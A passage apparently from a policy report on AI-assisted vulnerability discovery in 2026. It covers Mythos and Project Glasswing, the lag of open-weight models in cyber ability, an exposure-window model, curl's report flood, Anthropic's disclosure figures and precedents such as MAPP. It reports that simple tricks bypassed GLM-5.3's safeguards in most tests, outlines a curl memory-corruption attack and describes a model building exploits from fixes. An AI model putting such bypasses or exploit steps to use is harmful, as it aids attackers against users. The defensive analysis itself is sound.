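The record of flaws found in practice is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that after Glasswing began, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing's usage credits probably also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found only one new flaw, a minor one, in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool that other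 AI scanners had already searched.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and more accurately identifying which flaws were serious. Both save time for the people who check the reports.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once a model's files are public, its provider can no longer ban abusive customers or tighten its filters, so the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a rough guide to when attackers will have an ability that nobody can take back. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts each, and on its ranges. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, it got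 as far as a model almost seven months older. Most of AISI's 2025 tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

AISI was less confident in the range result because it has only a few ranges. It thought it had probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup for them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found the open model GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks, which supports the four-month figure. At list prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

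Open models did not at first match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK and US government institutes tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

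Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company also offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model and admitted it could not control what people did with GLM-5.3 once the files were public. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that attackers now had access to models comparable to Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

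Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when open ones look dangerous. Epoch AI, which sells no models, used its cyber index to put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in October. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), described GLM-5.3 as about equal to the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Those models would date from the spring of 2026, around the time Mythos Preview appeared.

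The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and its files followed in November. On three new ranges with stronger defenses, it did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
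| AISI, July, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 months |
| AISI, July, ranges | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October, index | GLM-5.3 (August) | Best closed models | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December, ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (files in November) | Mythos 5 (June) | About 5 months |

Open-weight models trail closed models by less time in general ability than in cyber ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models in overall performance. A defender who planned around general rankings would expect attackers to catch up a month or two sooner than they would.

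Half a year is enough time for a quick organization to repair a great deal of software, but too little for a slow one, so commentators who think the argument is already over because of these numbers go too far. For example, when the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organizations to prepare for AI-driven attacks, a security newsletter ran the headline *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

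### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between attackers gaining an ability and a defender having fixed the flaws it reveals. Counting in months from the day the first defenders get a model:

E = max(0, A + D + F − T)

- A is the access delay, the time until this defender gets the model.
- D is the time to find the flaws.
- F is the time to fix them, including installing the repairs.
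- T is the time until attackers have the ability.

The first three add up to the date when the defender finishes. If that date comes before the attackers arrive, the result would be negative, so the formula gives zero.

The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real set of firms. T is 6.5, the middle of Epoch AI's estimate.

- A firm approved on the first day takes one month to find its flaws and three to fix them. It finishes after 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 months, 2.5 months before the attackers arrive, so its exposure window is zero.
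- A firm admitted 4.5 months later works at the same speed. It finishes after 4.5 + 1 + 3 = 8.5 months and is exposed for 2 months. (Anthropic opened Mythos 5 scans to its Enterprise customers about that long after the launch of Mythos Preview.)
- Another late firm needs six months for repairs, perhaps because its software runs in machines that it can rarely switch off. It finishes after 4.5 + 1 + 6 = 11.5 months and is exposed for 5 months.

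The date when attackers get the ability is the least certain input. The table shows exposure in months for four possible dates, and also includes a firm that gets access on the first day but repairs slowly. Four months is the shortest lag AISI measured in July, and nine months is near the top of its 2025 range.

| Defender | T = 2 | T = 4 | T = 6.5 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at once, 3 months to fix | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
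| Approved at once, 6 months to fix | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Admitted after 4.5 months, 3 months to fix | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Admitted after 4.5 months, 6 months to fix | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

For a firm that takes three months to make repairs, getting access immediately rather than 4.5 months later shortens exposure by 4.5 months if attackers arrive in month 2 or month 4, by two months if they arrive at month 6.5, and not at all if they arrive in month 9. Early access therefore helps most when attackers are quick, which is also when it is least likely to protect the firm completely.

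Attackers could get a capable model early by stealing an approved user's login, bypassing a public model's filters, or working for a state with a strong model of its own. They may also already know about a flaw. Pesoli and colleagues point out that government contractors and private exploit sellers have searched mature software for more than two decades, so someone may already have found a flaw that has gone unrepaired for 27 years. For a flaw that attackers already know, T is zero and even the fastest firm in the example is exposed for four months.

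They could also arrive late. Matching a closed model on a benchmark doesn't show that a model can run a campaign against a defended company, and attackers often have easier options. In Verizon's 2025 figures, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches and by abusing credentials in 22%.

Late October 2026 is 6.5 months after Mythos Preview's launch. A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, which people called "Black October", came around then. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guessed that it mostly reflected more people and money going into patching. The timing is consistent with the 6.5-month estimate but doesn't confirm it, because disclosures are not attacks.

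### Spillover to outsiders

A defender without access still benefits when someone with access repairs software they both use. For example, manufacturers outside Glasswing could benefit from the wolfSSL repair. The advantage of approved firms is therefore smaller than it appears in the table.

The formula needs a small change for shared software. The outsider's finish time depends on when the repair comes out and how long the outsider takes to install it, not on the outsider's own access delay. Suppose an approved partner gets a library repaired by month 4. An outsider who updates within a month finishes by month 5, before attackers arrive at month 6.5, and has no exposure. One who takes four months finishes at month 8 and is exposed for 1.5 months.

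Spillover doesn't protect code that only the outsider uses. A regional hospital may run a common web server and a patient-records system written by a local contractor. Glasswing partners have probably searched the web server, but no defender except the hospital or the contractor has a reason to search the records system. Unless one of them gets access or uses a public model, its flaws remain until an attacker looks for them. Outsiders who run standard software and update it quickly therefore gain the most from spillover, while organizations with a lot of custom code depend more on getting access themselves.

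Attackers can also build exploits from published security fixes, and they no longer need a restricted model to do it. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 work from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. Users could not yet have protected themselves by updating.

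Attackers no longer have to find a flaw like that. Once they have a model this good, T is roughly the day the fix becomes public. The outsider who takes four months to install the library's fix could then be exposed for almost all of that time instead of 1.5 months.

### Whether repair matters more than discovery

Pesoli and colleagues argue that the debate about Mythos concentrates on the wrong part of the work. They call the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws "bugonomics", and split the cost of a search into five parts: generating candidate reports, checking them, showing what harm a flaw could do, preparing a fix, and having maintainers review and release it. AI has made candidates much cheaper to generate, so the work is now limited by the shortage of people to do the other four parts, as Anthropic also found in May.

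Pesoli and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's work with Mozilla on Firefox, which used Opus 4.6 before Mythos Preview appeared. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, of which 22, about one in five, turned out to be vulnerabilities. If an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check each report, checking them all takes 56 to 224 hours and, at $100 to $250 an hour, costs $5,600 to $56,000. By comparison, Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on the thousand runs that searched OpenBSD with Mythos Preview and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues acknowledge that the hours are an assumption, but the estimate shows that checking can easily cost as much as searching.

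The formula mostly supports them. The late firm that needs six months for repairs is exposed for five. Finding its flaws instantly would shorten that exposure by only one month, while halving its repair time would shorten it by three.

Finding more flaws can lengthen the time needed to fix them. A team that can repair 20 serious flaws a month needs three months if a scan finds 60, and six if a better model finds 120. In the table, if attackers arrive at month 6.5, the longer repair time raises the exposure of a firm approved at once from zero to half a month. The better model didn't make the software less safe, because the other 60 flaws already existed and attackers with the same model could have found them. If the team repairs the worst flaws first, the most dangerous part of its exposure ends long before month 7.

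In this example, admitting the slow, late firm on the first day would save it 4.5 months, which is more than it would save by halving its repair time. Pesoli and colleagues are right about firms that already have a good model, but much less so about firms still waiting for one. Repair speed matters more relative to access when waits are short, as with the two-day target that Anthropic now sets for its lowest tier.

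The formula also treats finding and fixing as separate, but a better model can speed up both. Mythos Preview's lower rate of false alarms reduces the time people spend checking, and a report with a working demonstration and a proposed patch leaves the maintainer less to do. The model can therefore relieve the bottleneck or make it worse, depending on whether the organization using it checks the findings before sending them to maintainers. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that scan open-source code to pay for that checking and send maintainers a tested fix. They would measure success by the number of fixes accepted per hour of a maintainer's time.

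Mythos Preview identified 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April. It had already built systems for generating tests, removing duplicate reports, sorting them and shipping patches, so it could repair the additional flaws that a stronger model found. Pesoli and colleagues warn that organizations with good results are the most likely to publish them. A project with two volunteers and no release staff could receive equally good reports and still be unable to act on most of them before attackers caught up.

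## Open-source maintainers

Many of the people expected to fix the flaws that restricted models find are volunteers. According to GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale*, the average cloud workload uses more than 500 outside components, many of them maintained by unpaid people. Open-source licenses let companies use the code without paying for it or telling its authors. The code usually comes with no guarantees, so maintainers rarely have a legal duty to fix a flaw. They also have no contract with the banks and hospitals that run the code, so they have no easy way to bill them for extra work.

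curl, a program and code library for moving data over the internet, is a well-documented example. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in about thirty billion installations, including phones, cars and medical devices. The project has no legal entity and belongs to no foundation. Apple has shipped curl since 2001 but has never sponsored it or bought support, Stenberg wrote in September 2026. He has worked on curl full time since 2019, paid for by sponsors and support customers, so it is better off than the many projects that rest on one unpaid person.

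Maintainers also find it hard to ignore reports, even if the law lets them. Stenberg has a reputation built over almost thirty years and paying customers who expect secure releases. If curl refused to list a real flaw in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, the reporter could appeal and someone else would list it.

### Three routes to a strong model

Maintainers can use a restricted model themselves, let someone with access scan their project, or receive reports from strangers who have already searched it.

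Individual maintainers can now apply for the lowest tier of Anthropic's verification program, but they still have to find time to run the scans and check the results. A foundation can take over some of that work, though curl doesn't have one to do so. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts hundreds of projects, received $1.5 million from Anthropic in April. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that the foundation's tooling team had already built an automated audit system for one of its own programs, then expanded it into a service for any Apache project.

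Anthropic scans projects for free through OSS Scanner. The service uses Mythos and other Claude models and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). Anthropic modeled it on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has tested important open-source projects with malformed input since 2016. Maintainers ask to join by submitting a change to the scanner's public code repository. Anthropic runs the scans on its own machines.

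AI findings most often reach maintainers as unsolicited reports, which they can avoid only by closing their inboxes. In *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (Axios, 2026), Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), said that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. By March, some were getting hundreds at once. He estimated that each report takes two to eight hours of unplanned work.

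The routes also differ in how much the maintainer controls. A maintainer who runs the model chooses which code to search and when to stop. One enrolled in a scanning service chooses only whether to take part, and one who gets unsolicited reports doesn't get that choice.

### The curl case

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it also offered Mythos Preview to open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), wrote that maintainers would get the tools free because the cost would otherwise deter them. The foundation had Alpha-Omega, its project for funding open-source security, make the offers.

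Alpha-Omega's representatives contacted Stenberg, who tells the story in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He accepted and signed the contract for access. Weeks later, he learned of a "hiccup somewhere". He then accepted an offer to have someone who already had access scan curl and send him the results. Not having access himself didn't matter much to him, since he would have had little time to experiment with the model anyway.

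The report arrived on May 6. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and almost none of these were false alarms.

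Stenberg concluded that the hype about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He could compare Mythos with earlier AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI, which had prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He allowed that those tools had already found the easy flaws and that Mythos might do better on other code. He also insisted that AI tools in general find far more flaws than older code analyzers, and that projects that don't use them leave those flaws for attackers.

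Meanwhile, strangers using AI were sending curl more security reports than ever. Stenberg had closed the project's bug bounty, which paid for reports, after a run of worthless AI-written submissions. From about March the reports became accurate, so the team could no longer dismiss them quickly. By late May, Stenberg counted more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Someone had to verify each claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out which release introduced the mistake and draft a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

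curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any release so far. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that one of them dated from 2001. All 18 were of low or medium severity.

The maintainers then stopped handling vulnerability reports for all of July, except for customers with paid support contracts. In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg wrote that anyone else with an emergency could buy a contract or wait until August. He later reported in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that nobody bought one, which he took to mean that curl's commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected the team to return in a month and fix everything for free, as it did. Either way, the pause gave the team no bargaining power, even though its code runs on billions of devices.

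The team feared a large number of saved-up reports when it reopened, but only seven came in the first week, according to Stenberg's weekly email of August 8. One of them described a real vulnerability.

On August 24 Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, six of which became published vulnerabilities, according to Fort (2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). Fort's company sells that system, but curl's maintainers decided which reports were real.

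Anthropic found the most serious flaw three weeks later. On September 15 Luna Tong, who works there, reported a mistake that she had found with OSS Scanner, before curl had enrolled in the service. Stenberg later explained how an attack would work:

1. The victim uploads a file to a malicious server.
2. The server interrupts the upload in a particular order. curl shuts down the transfer but keeps a pointer to memory that the application is about to release.
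3. While cleaning up, curl stores new data from the server in that same memory.
4. curl treats part of the data as the address of a function and runs whatever it finds there, so the server can choose what code runs on the victim's machine.

The upload has to be roughly 135 kilobytes, and the attacker has to predict a memory layout that varies from system to system, so a crash is the more likely result. The team still rated the flaw high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. It confirmed the report within hours, moved the next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on October 14 with 21 others.

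This weakens Stenberg's verdict from May, at least as a judgment on Anthropic's tools overall. It also shows that a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the code is secure. Mythos found nothing in late August, AISLE found six vulnerabilities within days, and Anthropic then found one worse than any of them. Stenberg didn't know which model produced the September report, and a better search method or human guidance could explain the difference as well as a better model could.

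The number of reports kept growing. From October 26, curl required people to report low- or medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help assess and fix them. Over 90% of past submissions were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the project aimed "to not drown". He conceded that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws and said the project saw no way to avoid this.

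At the end of October another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. On November 5 an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, with a separate report on each, and 23 ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg gave the team's verdicts on the 45:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
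| Neither | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but it was right to call the problem a vulnerability in only five. That number is low partly because curl had raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. One report was completely wrong. It had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the weakness it warned about. The reports were long, and most of the suggested patches needed more human work. Eleven of the bugs were still open on November 18, and Stenberg wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

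By Robinson's estimate, 45 reports would take a maintainer between 90 and 360 hours, or roughly two to nine weeks of full-time work. The September report took more skill to write and required much less work from curl's maintainers per serious flaw, because a person at Anthropic had picked out one important problem and supplied a complete demonstration.

curl isn't dependent on a restricted model in the sense that a bank searching its own payment software may be. Several companies and many independent researchers scan it, and the maintainers could lose any one of them without losing the ability to find flaws. They would lose some flaws, though, and the September one might have stayed in curl for a long time. curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world. A project that nobody has scanned before would probably get more from its first scan, and it would have fewer people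 to deal with the results. Larger projects are struggling too. Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of June 26 that the makers of wolfSSL, like most open-source projects, had been having trouble with the same flood.

### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall preserved the May 22, 2026 text, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives more counts for that date. Anthropic last updated the totals on November 2.

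| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws the models produced | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reviewed candidates the firms confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |

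The share of reported flaws with a known fix rose from 6% (97 of 1,596) to 12% (629 of 5,087). These percentages don't measure how many flaws maintainers eventually fix, because they count a flaw that Anthropic reported in the last week of October the same as one from April. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw, and many reports were recent because the total had tripled.

The May group allows a fairer test because all 1,596 of its reports were past the normal deadline by November 2, 164 days after the last one. Even if all 629 fixes were for that group, only 39% of its reports would have a known fix, and some of the fixes must have been for later reports.

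Other features of the count push the percentages up or down. Some maintainers repair a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic, which searches for such fixes with Claude, probably misses some. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and some of those are false alarms that nobody will fix. The curl team's verdicts suggest that many others describe bugs that a busy maintainer could reasonably leave alone. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reports fell between October and November because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and withdrawn findings. The percentages cover fixes in a project's own code and don't show how many users have installed them.

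Between the two dates, Anthropic sent 3,491 more reports and known fixes rose by 532, so reports went out more than six times as fast as fixes came in. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%. Anthropic links the acknowledgment count to the higher volume of reports maintainers now receive. Acknowledging a report takes a few minutes, so a fall that large suggests that some maintainers have stopped keeping up with their mail.

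Most of the models' findings have never reached anyone outside Anthropic. Outside firms had not reviewed 21,119 of the candidates (92%) in May, or 31,590 (83%) in November. Maintainers received 3,225 of the candidates unreviewed in November directly, but no outsider had seen the other 28,000 or so, about three quarters of the total.

It is hard to estimate how many of the 28,000 findings are real. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic sends them the ones it rates critical and high first, so that rate can't be applied to the rest. The 94% also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Even a real problem may not warrant a security response. In curl, 91% of the findings pointed to a real problem, but only 11% pointed to a vulnerability.

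The models' severity ratings have a similar weakness. Help Net Security, using figures from the security company Echo, looked at 27 early findings that had entered the CVE catalog. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' review. In one case, Mythos described an attacker taking control of other customers' workflows in the program Temporal, but the maintainers rated the flaw low because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Anthropic's own comparison shows much closer agreement, with Claude and the outside firms giving the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings. But the firms work with Anthropic, and a project's maintainers know best how people use the program.

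By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly to give them more time to design patches. Anthropic wrote that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. It now considers a project's existing load when deciding whom to contact. Slower reporting lets maintainers fix the worst flaws first, but unreported flaws stay in the code, where others may find them. Stenberg assumed that if curl had not asked for the 45 reports, someone else with a capable model would have sent many of them. Pressure on maintainers will grow in January, when Anthropic shortens its disclosure deadlines.

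### What the credits buy

In August Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which gives $35 million in Claude credits to organizations that help maintainers. The grants cover patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic began with a small number of larger pilot grants.

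In May, Stenberg instead asked for the companies that build on curl to buy support contracts, so that the project could pay more developers to share the work. He also wants reports that open with a short explanation written by a person and include a demonstration and a patch. Credits can cover producing the demonstration, drafting the patch and sorting reports before a maintainer sees them, but not developers' salaries.

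Open-source security does receive cash, but in smaller amounts. Of the $4 million that Anthropic gave in April, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and the rest to Apache. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants, managed by Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. GitHub also pays maintainers directly through its security fund, which gives each project $10,000 over a year along with training, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, called such commitments "a genuine start" and wanted similar support for GitHub's fund and other established programs.

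By a rough calculation, the labor might cost little. On November 2, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix. At Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours each, fixing them would take 9,000 to 36,000 hours, or 5 to 20 people working for a year. At $150,000 per person, that would cost at most $3 million, less than a tenth of the fund's face value. Robinson's estimate may be too low for hard flaws, and Anthropic's total was growing by more than 600 reports a month. Even so, the cost is small compared with what the companies are spending to find flaws.

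The money would be hard to spend well, however. The 4,458 flaws are spread over as many as 680 projects, an average of at least six or seven each, and the person who can judge a fix has usually known the code for years. A new hire needs that person's time before being able to help. Stenberg himself wrote that help would come "a little late" in the short term. The best argument for credits is that experienced maintainers' time is so scarce. If a model can write patches that a maintainer approves in ten minutes, it saves some of that time, and the fund's first two grant areas aim to do this. Zemlin quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who had been skeptical, as calling some AI patches "pretty good". At curl, a few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but most still needed someone to work through a long report and write the fix.

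Whether the fund reduces maintainers' work or adds to it therefore depends on who receives it. An organization with its own engineers could use the credits to test fixes and deliver finished patches, while one that spends them on more scanning would leave maintainers with more reports to handle. Anthropic also benefits, because recipients can spend the credits only on Claude, and projects that build their repair work around it may find it hard to switch when the credits run out.

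### The list of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's reports cover many vulnerabilities that attackers could still use. Anthropic has all of the reports, six outside security firms have the ones they reviewed, and each maintainer has those on one project. Glasswing partners have separate lists of flaws in their own products, which Anthropic doesn't include in these totals.

The November figures give a rough idea of the backlog's size. Besides the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent only 1,862 of those to maintainers. As many as 4,147 confirmed flaws were therefore unreported, though some duplicated flaws that maintainers already knew about. In May, 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting to be reported. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report them all. There are also the 28,000 candidates that no outsider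 has seen.

Anthropic publishes a hash of a detailed record for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. It reveals the project's name and the type of flaw only after the disclosure deadline has passed. Each record contains the flaw's exact location, a technical description and the steps to reproduce it. A thief would gain nothing from the public ledger but could use the records behind it to find weaknesses in hundreds of programs.

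A thief with those records could skip the search for flaws, which costs thousands of dollars for a typical serious flaw and often fails. Turning a described flaw into a working attack still takes skill, but freely downloadable models can now do much of that work. Defenders would lose their head start on the listed flaws on the day of the theft, including firms that had been approved on the first day. The unreported flaws would be the most dangerous, because their maintainers would not know there was anything to fix. Anthropic could respond by sending every report at once, but thousands of overloaded maintainers would then have to fix the most serious flaws in days.

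The danger from a stolen list is limited because many of the flaws are minor or hard to exploit, as curl's were, and some candidates are false positives. The list also loses value as open-weight models improve, since attackers can use them to find more of the same flaws in the public code. The newest and most subtle findings would be worth the most to a thief, and they are also the ones other tools are least likely to find.

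Anthropic can shrink its secret list of flaws only by reporting them to maintainers faster, but some maintainers have asked it to slow down to spare their volunteers. curl now keeps its own secret list very short by discussing minor flaws in public and keeping secret only the few it rates high or critical. This leaves curl's users exposed to publicly known minor flaws until the next release.

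## What earlier limited-sharing programs for software flaws show

Long before 2026, software and chip makers told a few trusted organizations about dangerous flaws before telling everyone else. As with Project Glasswing, the reasoning was that those who learn early can protect many others. Microsoft has run an early-warning program for security companies since 2008, and in 2017 a group of large firms spent half a year secretly preparing for two flaws in nearly all modern processors. Members leaked some of these secrets, and outsiders worked out others.

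### Microsoft's early-warning program

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes once a month. Attackers can start studying a fix the day it comes out, but many customers install it later. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives makers of security software early access to a technical description of each flaw, sometimes with proof-of-concept code (a small program that triggers the flaw). They use this information to write patterns that let their products recognize and block an attack. A hospital that runs one of those products then has some protection before it installs the fix.

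Microsoft admits companies that sell protection to its customers, write that protection themselves and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies that sell attack tools, including tools for penetration testing, cannot join. Applicants also have to declare any duty to report flaws to a third party. Members send Microsoft two reports after each release on how they used the information, and Microsoft can expel those that do too little. How early a member hears depends on its tier:

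| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours, without proof-of-concept code | Firms that the law obliges to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Firms with no such duty |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on attacks |
| Validate | By invitation | A few firms that test Microsoft's guidance |

Incident responders and national cyber agencies that don't qualify can join a side program, but it doesn't include the early guidance.

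The best-documented leak happened in 2012. The researcher Luigi Auriemma had found a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature and reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws on to vendors. Microsoft published the fix on March 13. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash machines without the fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the code contained a data packet that Auriemma had written and submitted with his report. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what MAPP members had received. Seven weeks after the leak, Microsoft named the Chinese security vendor Hangzhou DPTech Technologies as the source and expelled it from MAPP (Burt, 2012, *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*).

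This leak did limited damage. The fix was already out, and Microsoft knew of no public code that could take over a machine rather than just crash it. The leak was also unusually easy to recognize because the leaked code contained its author's test data.

The SharePoint attacks of 2025 were much more serious and are harder to explain. SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Attackers used flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025) linked one group of attackers to ransomware. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, reported that the attacks hit dozens of government agencies and corporations.

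Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative thought a MAPP member had most likely used the program's information to build the exploits. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*, he told Reuters that members had received notices on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft found that Chinese hackers were exploiting SharePoint as early as July 7, ProPublica reported. Microsoft published its first fix on July 8, and the hackers soon found a way around it.

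The dates support Childs to some extent. Hackers were at work on July 7, so they cannot have learned of the flaws by studying the fix, which came out the next day. The July 3 and July 7 notices also came five days and one day before the release, matching the intervals in Microsoft's tiers. If a member leaked the information, it was probably one that heard in June or on July 3, because a firm that heard on July 7 would have had only hours to pass it on. Microsoft gives longer notice to members it trusts more. But the attackers may have found the flaws themselves, and Microsoft declined to name any member.

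Microsoft changed its rules that same month. In August it confirmed to Bloomberg that it had limited access for members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments" (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). Those members now get a general written description instead of working code, according to Paganini (*After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

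Microsoft punished one firm in 2012 for its own conduct, but in 2025 it restricted every firm subject to a certain kind of law, including firms that had never leaked anything. Those firms could not regain access by improving their security. Anthropic's October rules for its verification program included a similar ground for refusal, the risk that "access could be compelled".

### China's 48-hour rule

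The law behind Microsoft's decision dates from July 12, 2021, and took effect that September. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, Atlantic Council, 2023) examines it. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Nobody may publish a flaw before there is a fix unless the product's owner and the ministry agree, and nobody may publish proof-of-concept code. Researchers may not give details to anyone overseas except the product's maker, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. The 48-hour requirement still applied in 2026, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

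Microsoft's tiers fit this timetable. If a MAPP notice counts as a discovery, a member with five days' notice would have to report the flaw to the ministry at least three days before Microsoft fixed it. A member with six hours' notice would have until 42 hours after the fix but could still report at once, so Microsoft has good reason to withhold the code as well.

Cary and Del Rosso traced where the reports go. The ministry shares them with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national incident-response center, which runs a database of its own. Organizations with access to that database include:

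- the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service
- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American insurer Anthem
- a university center in Shanghai that researches attack as well as defense

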